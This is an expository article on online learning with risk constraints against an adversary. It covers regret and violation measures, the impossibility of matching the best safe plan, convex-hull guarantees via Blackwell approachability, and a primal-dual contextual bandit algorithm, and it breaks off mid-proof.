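# Learning under a risk threshold against an adversary: how safety constraints change regret guarantees

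## Regret, risk thresholds and an adversarial environment

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that act while they learn. The algorithm, or learner, makes a series of decisions, observes at least part of each outcome, and adjusts its next decision. The aim is to prove guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one an opponent chose to do damage, without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Over a long run, the learner can be guaranteed to do almost as well as the best fixed plan chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence.

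A limit on risk upsets this. Suppose the learner must also keep its average risk below a threshold, where risk might be a robot's chance of a collision or a transmitter's use of power. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, showed that in general no learner can both respect the threshold and match the best fixed plan that respects it. Every positive result since then gives something up: it compares the learner with a weaker plan, promises only a share of the reward, restricts the opponent, or lets the learner ask for help. (The literature has several names for the quantity under the threshold, among them cost, penalty and constraint value. "Risk" covers them all here, and "loss" always means the separate quantity that the learner tries to minimise.)

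### Regret without a threshold

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the set-up with a guessing game. In each of T rounds, an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the adversary reveals it. The learner's loss is the squared error. The adversary is whatever produces the numbers, such as a stock market or the weather. It is called an adversary because the analysis assumes nothing about the source, and so covers the worst case too.

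The learner's total error is a poor score, because numbers that jump about are hard for anyone to guess. So the score is relative. Take the single guess that would have done best if the learner had made it in every round (here, the average of all the numbers) and subtract its total loss from the learner's. The difference is the regret:

R(T) = [ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − min over u of [ℓ₁(u) + … + ℓ_T(u)]

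Here xₜ is the learner's decision in round t, ℓₜ gives the loss of each possible decision in that round, and u is a decision that stays the same in every round. The learner competes against the plan on the right-hand side, called the comparator. If the learner maximises reward instead of minimising loss, the two sides swap places.

The goal is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round tends to zero. Regret of order √T qualifies. Ignoring constants, it is about 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Because regret is measured against the best fixed plan, a learner with tiny regret still does badly if every fixed plan is bad.

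The obvious strategy is to play whatever choice would have been best so far. It works well in the guessing game, where Orabona bounds its regret by 4 + 4 ln T, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds, but it can fail in other games. Suppose the learner picks a number x between −1 and 1, and the loss is x times a slope set by the adversary. The slope is −0.5 in the first round, then alternates between +1 and −1. After each round, the best choice so far is the end of the interval where the next slope gives a loss of 1. The learner therefore loses 1 in every round after the first, while always choosing x = 0 would lose nothing.

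Online gradient descent fixes this by moving less. It takes a small step against the slope of the latest loss and, if the step leaves the permitted set, returns to the nearest point in the set. For convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones, including flat planes), Orabona shows that the regret is at most D·L·√T, where D is the width of the permitted set and L is the steepest slope the adversary may use. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

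A learner choosing from a short list of actions also needs to randomize. Hazan (2019) explains why in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, using two options, one right and one wrong in each round. If the learner follows a deterministic rule, an adversary that knows the rule can make it wrong in all T rounds, while one fixed option is wrong in at most T/2. If the learner draws its action at random, the adversary can know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A standard method keeps a weight for each of N actions or advisers, shrinks the weights of those that erred, and draws in proportion to weight. With a well-chosen rate of shrinking, its expected regret is at most about 2√(T ln N). The comparator may also be a random mix of actions, with the same probabilities in every round.

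Hazan also requires the losses to be bounded. Otherwise the adversary could make the first loss enormous and each later loss smaller than the one before, and the learner would never recover from the first round.

### A threshold is not a price

*Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Dey and Kapoor, 2016) adds a risk threshold. Every action in every round has a loss and a risk, both between 0 and 1, and the learner's average risk must stay at or below a level β set in advance. Why not add a fixed penalty λ per unit of risk to the loss and reuse the √T guarantee?

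Replacing the limit on risk with a penalty in the reward would make the problem much simpler, as Mannor and colleagues remark, but it would also change the problem. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the penalized version as an auxiliary problem in a proof. The learner there receives its reward plus λ times the threshold minus the risk. Nothing limits the risk in this version, so enough reward can justify any amount of it.

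When rewards and risks follow fixed laws, it is reasonable to look for a λ that produces the right amount of risk, although finding it requires knowing those laws. In a changing environment, the right λ depends on what the environment does later, as a small example shows.

Suppose a learner has two actions. The careful action has no reward and no risk. The fast action has a risk of 1, and the threshold on average risk is 0.5, so the learner can take the fast action in at most half of all rounds. To make the problem easier, we assume the learner always knows the fast action's current reward, which is 0.5 for the first half of the run.

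- If it pays 1 in the second half, the learner should wait and spend its whole allowance there. Any price between 0.5 and 1 leads to that behaviour.
- If it pays 0 in the second half, the learner should spend the allowance at once, and this takes a price below 0.5.

The two futures are identical for the first half of the rounds. With a fixed penalty of 0.25 per unit of risk, a learner in the richer future takes the fast action in every round and finishes with an average risk of 1, twice the threshold. With a fixed penalty of 0.75, a learner in the poorer future never takes the fast action and earns no reward. Primal-dual methods, a common family of algorithms for these problems, therefore adjust the penalty during the run.

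### Counting the breaches

Under a risk threshold, the comparator must also be safe, so regret measures how much worse the learner does than the best plan that respects the threshold. Regret alone is close to meaningless here, because a learner could easily beat that plan by ignoring the threshold. Researchers therefore report a second figure for violations of the threshold. That figure is not enough by itself either, since a learner could easily avoid violations by doing nothing useful.

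The net risk of a round is its risk minus the threshold, so it is positive for a breach and negative when there is slack. The violation is the sum of net risk over all rounds, so safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Sun and colleagues want the violation to be sublinear, which makes the average risk respect the threshold in the long run. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) uses a stricter measure, the positive violation, which sums net risk only over the rounds that breach the threshold.

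The gap between the violation and the positive violation can be arbitrarily large. Suppose net risk alternates between +1 and −1 over 1,000 rounds. The learner meets its target exactly on average, so the violation is 0, but it breaks the limit every other round, so the positive violation is 500.

Only a positive violation of zero means that no round was unsafe, and even a small average can include large breaches. A total of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, but it could come from a violation of 1 in each of the first 100 rounds, when the learner knew least.

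### Seeing only what one did

In the guessing game, the learner finds out afterwards what the loss would have been for every other guess. This is called full feedback, and it is often unavailable. For example, a doctor who prescribes one drug does not see how the patient would have done on another. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees the loss and risk of only the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler who pulls one arm learns nothing about the others.

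Sublinear regret survives this, at a price. The learner can rebuild an estimate of what it did not see by dividing each observed loss by the probability with which it chose that action, and putting down zero for all the others. If it chose an action with probability 0.1 and saw a loss of 0.5, it records 5. It records zero in the other nine cases out of ten, so the estimate is right on average, though it jumps about a good deal. For d actions and losses of at most 1, Orabona shows that the best attainable regret is of order √(dT), against √(T ln d) with full feedback. Ten actions and 10,000 rounds make that about 316 instead of 152, constants aside. (He assumes that the adversary, which may know the algorithm, fixes all losses before the game starts. Against an adversary that reacts to the learner's moves, the usual definition of regret stops making good sense, because a different plan would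 have met different losses.)

Under bandit feedback, the learner has to take an action to find out how risky it is. The learner may therefore discover that an action exceeds the risk threshold only by causing harm.

### Decisions that lead to further decisions

So far, a decision in one round has not affected the options in later rounds. In reinforcement learning, it can. The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. In each state the learner picks an action, incurs a loss and moves to the next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run through a fixed number of steps, after which the process returns to its starting state.

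Regret is defined much as before, except that an episode replaces a round, a policy replaces a single decision, and T counts episodes. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies a version of the problem in which the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, while an adversary may change the losses arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the states it passed through and the losses and risks it met there.

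A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) assigns a risk to every state-action pair and requires the expected total risk of an episode not to exceed a threshold. Because the limit applies to the average, a single episode can exceed it. For example, if a delivery robot may have at most 0.1 expected collisions per trip, a policy that averages 0.1 is within the limit, even though some trips will include a collision.

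Safe exploration means keeping risk acceptable while learning. A learner that knows neither the transitions nor the risks cannot tell which policies are safe before its first episode, so Zuo and Stradi give it a baseline policy that is known to be safe, though perhaps poor. The baseline's usefulness depends on its safety margin. A policy's safety margin is the amount by which its expected risk stays below the threshold, or the smallest such amount if there are several thresholds. With the robot's limit of 0.1, a baseline with an expected risk of 0.08 has a margin of 0.02. If the safest possible policy has an expected risk of 0.03, the largest attainable margin, called the Slater margin and written ρ, is 0.07. The baseline's margin gives the learner room to try policies that it does not yet trust. A learner whose baseline has a margin far below ρ may not know how to find policies with larger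 margins.

### Where the problems differ

Results in this field can look contradictory because they rest on different assumptions, starting with who controls the risks. If the risk of every decision is known and never changes, the threshold hardly matters, because the learner can discard the unsafe decisions at the start and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, provided the remaining set is still convex. If risks are unknown but follow a fixed distribution, as in Zuo and Stradi's problem, the learner can estimate them with increasing confidence. If the adversary sets them afresh in each round, a decision that was safe in every past round may be unsafe in the next. Mannor and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to treating their problem as standard online convex optimisation, where the set of permitted decisions is fixed, since in their problem the set depends partly on the opponent's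 moves.

The comparator matters just as much. Consider a threshold of 0.5 and a plan whose risk is 0 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. Its average risk is 0.45, so it is safe on average but not in every round. If the comparator only has to be safe on average, more plans qualify, and the best of them may earn more and is harder to match. Sun and colleagues measure their learner against plans that are safe in every round, because a learner cannot in general match the best plan in the larger class. Their learner only has to stay within the threshold over the long run, so its constraint is looser than the comparator's.

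The threshold may apply to the average over the whole run, to every round, or to every episode. An average lets the learner make up for early breaches with later caution. A limit on every episode rules this out and applies from the first episode, before the learner has seen any data, so results for this kind of limit usually start from a baseline policy.

Offsetting also assumes that later restraint can make up for earlier harm. This is reasonable for a power budget, since a transmitter that used too much energy this hour can use less in the next, but not for a robot that has injured someone. Much of the theory implicitly assumes reversibility. Bounded losses limit how much any single round can add to the total. Starting every episode from the same state erases the consequences of the previous one. Without episodes, analyses such as *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*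 use the diameter of the process, which is the time the quickest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. The diameter is finite when every state can be reached from every other, and infinite when there is a state from which the learner cannot return.

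## A two-action game in which the best safe plan cannot be matched

The impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues can be shown with only two actions for the learner, two for the adversary and a single threshold. It first appeared in a conference paper, *Online Learning with Constraints*, by Mannor and Tsitsiklis. In each round, the learner chooses bold or cautious and the adversary simultaneously chooses calm or rough. The pair of choices determines a reward and a risk. The threshold on average risk is 0, so the risks in the table are also net risks.

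| | Adversary plays calm | Adversary plays rough |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays bold | reward 1, risk −1 | reward 1, risk +1 |
| Learner plays cautious | reward 0, risk −1 | reward −1, risk −1 |

Bold always earns more than cautious, and its only drawback is a risk of +1 when the adversary plays rough. Cautious has a risk of −1 whatever the adversary does, so the Slater margin is 1 and the learner can lower its average risk at any time. Even though it always has this safe option, the learner cannot match the best safe plan.

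### What the best safe plan earns

Let q be the share of rounds in which the adversary plays rough. A fixed plan plays bold with some probability α in every round and cautious otherwise. Bold earns 1 in every round, while cautious loses 1 in a share q of them, so the plan's average reward is

α − (1 − α)q

Bold has an average risk of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and cautious has −1, so the plan's average risk is

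α(2q − 1) − (1 − α) = 2αq − 1

Both quantities grow with α. The best safe plan therefore uses the largest α that keeps 2αq − 1 at or below 0. If the adversary plays rough at most half the time, α = 1 qualifies and the plan earns 1 per round. If it plays rough more often, the largest safe α is 1/(2q). Mannor and colleagues call the resulting reward the reward-in-hindsight:

- r\*(q) = 1 if q ≤ 1/2
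- r\*(q) = 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q if q ≥ 1/2

It stays at 1 until q reaches 1/2 and then falls to 0 at q = 1.

A learner attains this benchmark if, against every adversary, its average reward falls short of r\*(q) by at most a vanishing amount and its average risk exceeds the threshold by at most a vanishing amount, where q is the fraction of rounds so far that were rough. Both conditions must hold at every sufficiently late round, not just at a final round known in advance.

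### An adversary that switches

The adversary can prevent this with a simple rule:

1. Play rough until the learner's share of bold rounds since the start is 3/4 or less.
2. Play calm for as many rounds as step 1 has just taken, then go back to step 1.

Step 1 has to end if the learner respects the threshold. If it never ended, the adversary would play rough forever, q would tend to 1, and a learner that played bold in more than 3/4 of rounds would have a long-run average risk above 1/2. To get back to the threshold, the learner must reduce its share of bold rounds towards 1/2, passing 3/4 on the way.

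Each cycle has equal numbers of rough and calm rounds, so q is 1/2 at the end of every cycle and the benchmark is 1. Suppose a cycle ends at round n and its calm phase began after round m. The calm phase is no longer than everything before it, so m is at least n/2. By round m the learner has played bold at most 3m/4 times. Even if it plays bold in all the remaining rounds, its total number of bold rounds is at most

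3m/4 + (n − m) = n − m/4 ≤ 7n/8

A bold round earns 1, and any other round earns 0. The learner's average reward is therefore at most 7/8, against a benchmark of 1. However long the game lasts, this average is at least 1/8 below the benchmark at the end of every cycle.

Suppose that in the first cycle the learner has played bold 300 times and cautious 100 times when the adversary switches. Its total reward is 200 and its total risk is +200. It then plays bold through 400 calm rounds and finishes with a reward of 600 over 800 rounds, or 0.75 per round. The average is below 7/8 because each cautious round in the rough phase subtracted 1 from its total reward. Its total risk ends at −200, so it has slack that it could have used earlier.

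Playing bold in all 800 rounds earns 800 and ends with a total risk of exactly 0, but the total risk is +400 halfway through. The learner cannot safely let its risk climb that high, because it has no guarantee that calm rounds will follow.

Mannor and colleagues note that the learner may be able to attain the benchmark at thresholds other than 0. With a threshold of 1, for instance, bold is safe in every round, so the learner can play it all the time.

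### Two futures with the same first half

The switching argument concerns a game without a fixed end in which the average risk is checked repeatedly. The following example, which is not from Mannor and colleagues, shows the same conflict in a game of known length with a single check at the end.

A game lasts 1,000 rounds. The safe action always has a reward of 0 and a net risk of 0. In the first 500 rounds, the risky action has a reward of 1 and a net risk of +1. In the last 500 its reward is 0, and its net risk depends on which of two futures arrives:

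- In future A, its net risk is −1.
- In future B, its net risk is +1.

The learner knows all of this except which future it is in. In future A, always taking the risky action earns 500 with a total net risk of 500 − 500 = 0, so this plan is safe on average, and it is also the best fixed plan. In future B, any fixed plan that uses the risky action at all breaches the threshold, so the best safe plan never uses it and earns 0.

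Suppose the learner takes the risky action in a fraction α of the rounds in the first half. It earns 500α and builds up a net risk of 500α. In future A, the learner can remove that risk by taking the risky action in the second half, but it can earn nothing more, so its regret is 500(1 − α). In future B, no action has a negative net risk, so the violation is 500α even if the learner takes only the safe action from then on.

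| Share α of risky rounds in the first half | Regret in future A | Violation in future B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The two figures sum to 500 for every α, so one of them is always at least 250. In a game of T rounds, one of them is at least T/4, which means the learner cannot keep both sublinear. Drawing actions at random does not help, since the expected regret and the expected violation still sum to 500. Nor would a better algorithm, because the first half contains no information about the second. (The zero margin does matter in this example: if the safe action had a negative net risk, the learner in future B could work off some of its violation.)

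### What the learner can still attain

Mannor and colleagues give the closed convex hull of r\* as the most the learner can guarantee when r\*(q) is out of reach. The hull follows the path of a string pulled tight underneath the graph of r\*, touching the graph where it can and running straight wherever the graph bulges upwards. In the bold and cautious game, the hull is a straight line from 1 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 1, so the attainable reward is 1 − q.

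| Share q of rough rounds | Best safe plan, r\*(q) | Attainable reward, 1 − q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is widest at q = 1/2, where the learner can guarantee only half of what the best safe plan earns. The guarantee is still useful because a learner that attains 1 − q earns more than 0, the most a safe learner can earn against an adversary that always plays rough, whenever the adversary is milder than that.

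The formula for the hull explains where the loss comes from. Split the game into stretches, where stretch i takes up a share wᵢ of the rounds and the adversary plays rough in a share qᵢ of them. Then the hull at q is

rᶜ(q) = the smallest value of w₁r\*(q₁) + w₂r\*(q₂) + …, over all splits with w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … = q

In some games this smallest value is a limit that no split reaches. A learner that attains the hull does at least as well as following the best safe plan for each stretch separately, but it may miss the gains from balancing one stretch against another. When q = 1/2, the worst split is one half all rough, where the best safe plan earns 0, and one half all calm, where it earns 1, for an average of 1/2.

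Mannor and colleagues use a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 to prove that the hull is attainable. The theorem concerns games in which each round yields a list of numbers and the player wants the average list to end up in a target set. The player can achieve this if the set is closed and convex and if, for every mix of actions the adversary might use, the player has a response whose expected outcome lies in the set. In this case the list contains the reward, the risk and the adversary's action, and the target set contains every outcome with a safe average risk and a reward of at least rᶜ(q). The best safe plan against each mix is such a response, as long as a safe plan exists. Mannor and colleagues assume that one does, because otherwise the adversary could keep playing a mix against which no plan is safe.

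The theorem does not apply to r\* because the target set is not convex. An all-calm stretch with a reward of 1 meets the benchmark, and so does an all-rough stretch with a reward of 0. An equal mix of the two has q = 1/2 and an average reward of 1/2, which is below the benchmark of 1 at that q.

### Why one threshold allows nothing higher

With a single threshold, no continuous benchmark above the hull is attainable. Mannor and colleagues prove this by having the adversary order the stretches unfavourably for the learner, starting with those where a slightly higher threshold would increase the learner's reward most.

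Even a learner that knows the whole schedule must be within the threshold at the end of each stretch. It can save risk for later stretches but cannot borrow from them. Saving gains nothing, because extra risk is worth no more later. So the learner can do no better than follow the best safe plan for each stretch, and its reward is the weighted average in the formula for the hull.

In the bold and cautious game, the rough stretch comes first. Against an adversary that always plays rough, the average reward and the average risk are both 2α − 1, so each extra unit of risk adds one unit of reward. In the calm stretch, extra risk adds no reward because bold is already safe. A learner that is within the threshold at the end of the rough half has played bold in at most half of those rounds, so it has earned at most 0. It then earns at most 1 per round in the calm half, so its overall average is at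 most 1/2. The adversary can repeat this schedule with longer and longer stretches, so that earlier ones have little effect on the averages. The switching rule described earlier guarantees a shortfall of 1/8 instead of 1/2, but its proof is shorter.

This proof ranks the stretches by one number, so it works only with a single threshold. With two thresholds, extra risk of one kind might be worth most in one stretch and extra risk of the other kind in another. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have since proved for general constrained problems that every attainable benchmark, continuous or not, lies on or below the convex hull. They explain the gap by noting that a learner must respect the threshold throughout, while the plan in hindsight has to respect it only on average.

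### When only one side affects the risk

The obstacle disappears if the learner's action alone determines the risk. The same plans are then safe whatever the adversary does. Each plan's average reward is a straight line in q, and the maximum of these lines is a convex curve. A convex curve is its own convex hull, so the learner can attain the full reward-in-hindsight.

Mannor and colleagues give an example in which the learner's first action always has risk 1 and its second always has risk 0. The first action earns a reward of 1 when the adversary plays its first action, and the second earns a reward of 1 when the adversary plays its second. With a risk threshold of 1/2, the learner may use its first action at most half the time. If the adversary plays its second action a fraction q of the time, the best safe plan earns q or 1/2, whichever is larger, and the learner can match it. A transmitter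 with a power budget can also match its best safe plan if its power use depends only on its own setting.

If the adversary alone determines the risk, then either all of the learner's responses to a given adversary's mix are safe or none are. Mannor and colleagues assume that a safe response always exists, so the learner can ignore the threshold and run an ordinary algorithm.

### Playing against a forecast

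Blackwell's theorem shows that a suitable strategy exists, but using it directly requires finding the nearest point of the target set in each round, and Mannor and colleagues had no efficient way to do that. So they also describe a strategy based on forecasts. In each round, a forecaster announces the probability of each action the adversary might take, and the learner plays the best safe plan for that forecast. If the forecast probability of rough is 0.8, the learner plays bold with probability 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625.

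The forecasts have to be calibrated, which means that each one matches the actual frequency over the rounds in which it was made. If the forecaster announces a 70% chance of rough in 200 rounds, the adversary must have played rough in about 140 of them. Individual forecasts can still be poor. A forecaster that always announces 50% is calibrated if the adversary plays rough half the time, even if the adversary predictably alternates.

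To see why this attains the hull, group the rounds by forecast:

1. Within each group, the adversary's actual behaviour is close to the forecast. The plan was safe against the forecast, so the average risk of the group is at most slightly above the threshold.
2. For the same reason, the learner's average reward in the group is close to r\* at the forecast.
3. Over the whole game, the reward is close to a weighted average of these values of r\*, and the forecasts themselves average out to q. The hull is the smallest value that any such average can take, so the learner earns at least that much.

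The learner earns more than the hull guarantees if the forecasts are close together. If the adversary tosses a fair coin in every round, the calibrated forecasts settle near 1/2, and the learner plays bold almost all the time and earns nearly 1, although the hull guarantees only 1/2. More generally, Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2013), in *Opportunistic Strategies for Generalized No-Regret Problems*, prove that their forecast-based algorithm attains the full reward-in-hindsight whenever the adversary's play is stationary, even if the learner does not know this beforehand.

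Some later work relies on weaker forecasts. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) uses forecasts that are unbiased over the rounds in which the learner takes any given action. The learner takes only actions whose predicted risk is within the threshold. Because risk is linear in the outcome in this setting, the total actual risk cannot be much larger than the total predicted risk. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, point out that full calibration is impossible at √T rates against an adversary. Their weaker forecasts give regret of about √T, but against a weaker comparator than r\*.

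### A test on processor power

Mannor and colleagues tried the forecasting idea on a program that decides when to put a computer's processor to sleep. Windows interrupts the processor every 16 milliseconds. At each interrupt, the program decides how long to wait before doing so, in steps of a tenth of the interval. Its reward is the share of the interval that the processor spends asleep. If another interrupt arrives while the processor is asleep, the processor must wake, which causes a delay the user may notice, and the program incurs a risk of 1. With the threshold at 0.3, this may happen in at most 30% of intervals.

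They knew of no efficient way to produce calibrated forecasts, so they tested two substitutes that lack the guarantee:

- The weighted predictor favours actions whose reward minus λ times risk has been high. It doubles λ when the average risk so far is above the threshold and halves it otherwise, which makes it a simple primal-dual method.
- The tracking forecaster predicts the next interrupt from past ones and gives more weight to recent ones. It plays the best safe plan against its forecast, unless the average risk is already above the threshold. In that case it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

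The tracking forecaster and the weighted predictor both ran on a trace from MobileMark 2005, a benchmark that simulates an average Windows user. The 90-minute trace contains more than 500,000 interrupts, including the regular ones. For the same average risk, the tracking forecaster earned more reward.

This is encouraging for the idea of acting on forecasts, but it is a weak test of the theory. It uses a single recorded trace, so the interrupts could not react to the program's choices as the adversary does in the proof. The model also assumes at most one extra interrupt per interval. The tracking forecaster is calibrated in general only when there are two possible outcomes, and this problem has ten.

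### Speed and computation since 2009

Mannor and colleagues left open how quickly a learner can approach the hull and how much computation this takes. Existing theory gave an error bound that shrinks like t^(−1/3) after t rounds, and no learner can improve on t^(−1/2). Approximately calibrated forecasts required exponential computation, and it was unclear whether learning under a threshold was just as hard.

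Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, answered both questions for the hull. Their algorithm needs neither calibrated forecasts nor the nearest point of the target set. It keeps one running average of the learner's actual outcomes and another of target outcomes, and brings the first closer to the second. Each round has three steps:

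1. Compute the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction in which the learner needs to improve.
2. Solve a zero-sum game in which the learner wants to move in that direction and an imaginary opponent wants to prevent it. The solution gives the learner's mix of actions for this round and the opponent's worst-case mix.
3. Find the best safe plan against the imaginary opponent's mix, and add its outcome to the average of target outcomes.

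The learner's actual outcome in each round is at least as far along the chosen direction as the new target outcome, whatever the real adversary does. This makes the difference between the average actual outcome and the average target outcome shrink. The target outcomes all come from best safe plans, so their average lies in the convex target set. After n rounds, the learner's average outcome is at most D/√n from that set, where D is the largest distance between any two single-round outcomes. After 10,000 rounds, that is 1% of D, whereas a rate of n^(−1/3) would give about 4.6%, ignoring constants. With ordinary numerical thresholds, the steps require only linear programs, which computers solve efficiently.

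The algorithm does not automatically give the extra reward that calibrated play earns against a mild adversary. That reward originally depended on calibrated forecasts. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) cites recent proofs that no forecaster can reach calibration error δ in a number of rounds polynomial in both 1/δ and the number of dimensions of the adversary's choices.

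Marinov and colleagues avoid calibration. Their guarantee improves if the adversary uses only part of its range, even if the learner does not know which part. Suppose that in the bold and cautious game the adversary's probability of playing rough always stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The string under the graph then runs only from r\*(0.4) = 1 to r\*(0.6) ≈ 0.73, so at q = 1/2 the learner can guarantee about 0.87 instead of 0.5.

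Their efficient algorithm converges at a rate of T^(−1/4), and another that takes longer to run converges faster, at T^(−1/3). The rate improves to T^(−1/2) when the adversary's choices have at most two dimensions, as in the bold and cautious game. It is still open whether an efficient algorithm can reach that rate in general, and whether one with polynomial rates exists for adversaries that stay within a limited range most of the time but not always.

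In *Approachability in Unknown Games*, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014) argue that convex hulls are too weak as targets and claim stronger guarantees for learning under a threshold than the 2009 strategies provided. In a game with known payoffs and one threshold, the 2009 bound still rules out any continuous benchmark above the hull, so any improvement has to come from elsewhere, such as games whose payoffs the learner does not know in advance. Much of the later research no longer uses the hull. As Bechavod and colleagues note, it usually compares the learner with plans that are safe in every round.

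## A contextual bandit with a risk threshold: competing with plans that are safe in every round

Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2017), in *Safety-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandit*, restore sublinear regret by weakening the comparator. The comparator must stay within the risk threshold in every round, while the learner must do so only on average over the long run. The adversary can still choose new losses and risks each round, and the learner still receives only bandit feedback.

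### Contexts and experts

In a contextual bandit, the learner receives some information before it acts. In a clinical trial, this context might be a patient's history, and the actions, called arms, would be the treatments. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary prepares a context, plus a loss and a risk between 0 and 1 for each of K arms.
2. The learner sees the context and assigns a probability to each arm.
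3. The learner draws an arm and sees that arm's loss and risk.

The average risk should not exceed a threshold β.

A single fixed arm would be a poor comparator because the context is there to let the learner treat different patients differently. So the learner has a list of N experts, where an expert is any rule that turns a context into probabilities over the arms, such as a clinical guideline or a trained model. The learner gives each expert a weight and takes the weighted average of their probabilities. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the first expert always recommends arm A, and the second splits evenly between A and B. The learner then plays A with probability 0.85 and B with probability 0.15.

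The comparator is a fixed mix of experts, which can have a lower loss than any single expert that meets the threshold. Suppose a fast expert always has a loss of 0 and a risk of 1, a careful expert always has a loss of 0.5 and a risk of 0, and the threshold is 0.2. Only the careful expert is safe alone. A mix that follows the fast expert 20% of the time and the careful expert otherwise has an average risk of 0.2, which just meets the threshold, and an average loss of 0.4.

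### What the weaker comparator gives up

Sun and colleagues assume that at least one fixed mix of experts has an expected risk of at most β in every round, and they measure regret against the best such mix. The expectation is taken over the random draw, so the 20% mix above counts as safe even though one draw in five has a risk of 1.

This comparator is much weaker in the two-futures game of the previous section. Always taking the risky action earned 500 in future A and was safe on average, but it breached the threshold in each of the first 500 rounds, as does any fixed plan that ever uses the risky action. The best plan that is safe in every round therefore earns 0 instead of 500, and a learner that always takes the safe action has no regret and no violation in either future.

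The bold and cautious game gives a less extreme comparison. In a rough round, a plan is safe only if it plays bold with probability at most 1/2. If any round is rough, a fixed plan without a context must keep to that limit in every round. It then earns (1 − q)/2 per round, where q is the share of rough rounds. Mannor and colleagues showed that a learner can guarantee twice as much, 1 − q, so their older result is stronger in this game.

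The gap closes if the context reveals whether the round will be rough. An expert can then play bold in calm rounds and toss a fair coin in rough ones. This plan is safe in every round and earns 1 − q. Sun and colleagues also do not require the learner to know the game's payoffs.

*A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni and Celli, 2022) instead uses a comparator that only has to be safe on average, but it guarantees the learner only a fraction of that comparator's reward.

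### A price that follows the breaches

The algorithm is a primal-dual method. Its primal variables are the weights on the experts, and its dual variable is a penalty λ per unit of risk. The algorithm adjusts λ after every round because no fixed value works for every possible future.

The combined objective for a round is

loss + λ × (risk − β) − (δμ/2) × λ²

Here the loss and risk are those of the learner's current mix, μ is the step size, and δ controls how strongly the last term penalizes a large multiplier on the risk constraint. The algorithm adjusts the weights to decrease this quantity and the multiplier to increase it. When the mix's risk exceeds the threshold, raising the multiplier increases the quantity until the last term outweighs the gain.

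After each round, the algorithm makes two updates:

- **Weights:** each expert gets a score equal to its loss plus λ times its risk. The algorithm multiplies the expert's weight by exp(−μ × score), then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1.
- **Price:** the new price is λ + μ × (net risk − δμλ), or 0 if that is negative.

The weight update is the standard method for choosing among experts, with a risk penalty added to the loss. The penalty's multiplier λ rises after a round that exceeds the risk threshold and falls after a round below it. The extra term δμλ reduces λ more strongly as λ grows. Net risk is at most 1 − β, so with a small enough step λ cannot exceed (1 − β)/(δμ).

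Here are four rounds with the fast and careful experts, a threshold of 0.2, μ = 1 and δ = 0.1. The step is much larger than the theory recommends so that the changes are visible. In this example, the learner sees both experts' losses and risks after each round.

| Round | Price λ | Weight on fast | Net risk of the mix | Score of fast | Score of careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
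| 2 | 0.30 | 0.62 | +0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.67 | +0.47 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.62 | +0.42 | 1.09 | 0.50 |

The penalty on risk starts at zero, so the fast expert gains weight at first even though the mix is already over the threshold. In round 3, the penalty passes 0.5 and the fast expert's score becomes worse than the other expert's, so it starts to lose weight. The mix first drops below the threshold in round 7, when the fast expert's weight is about 0.12. By then the violation has reached almost 2, and the learner has only begun to reduce it.

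Breaching the risk threshold also lowers the learner's loss. Over the first four rounds, its expected loss is about 0.79, compared with 1.6 for the best safe mix, so its regret is negative.

The last term of the objective can let a small breach of the risk threshold persist, because the multiplier λ stops moving only when the net risk equals δμλ. At λ = 0.5, where the two experts' scores are equal, the breach would be 0.05 per round. Smaller steps reduce it.

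### Why the violation grows faster than the regret

Sun and colleagues first prove their bounds for full feedback, where the learner sees the whole loss and risk functions after each round. The method can be seen as two ordinary online learning algorithms, one choosing the weights and the other choosing the price. Each has a standard regret bound. Adding these and using a step μ of order 1/√T gives, up to constants c and C,

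regret + λ × violation − S − c√T × λ² ≤ C√T

This holds for every fixed λ ≥ 0. We can choose λ freely in the proof, and it is separate from the Lagrange multiplier used in each round. S is the sum, over all rounds, of that round's multiplier times the comparator's net risk. The two standard bounds also contain terms that grow with the square of the multiplier, which the last term of the combined objective cancels.

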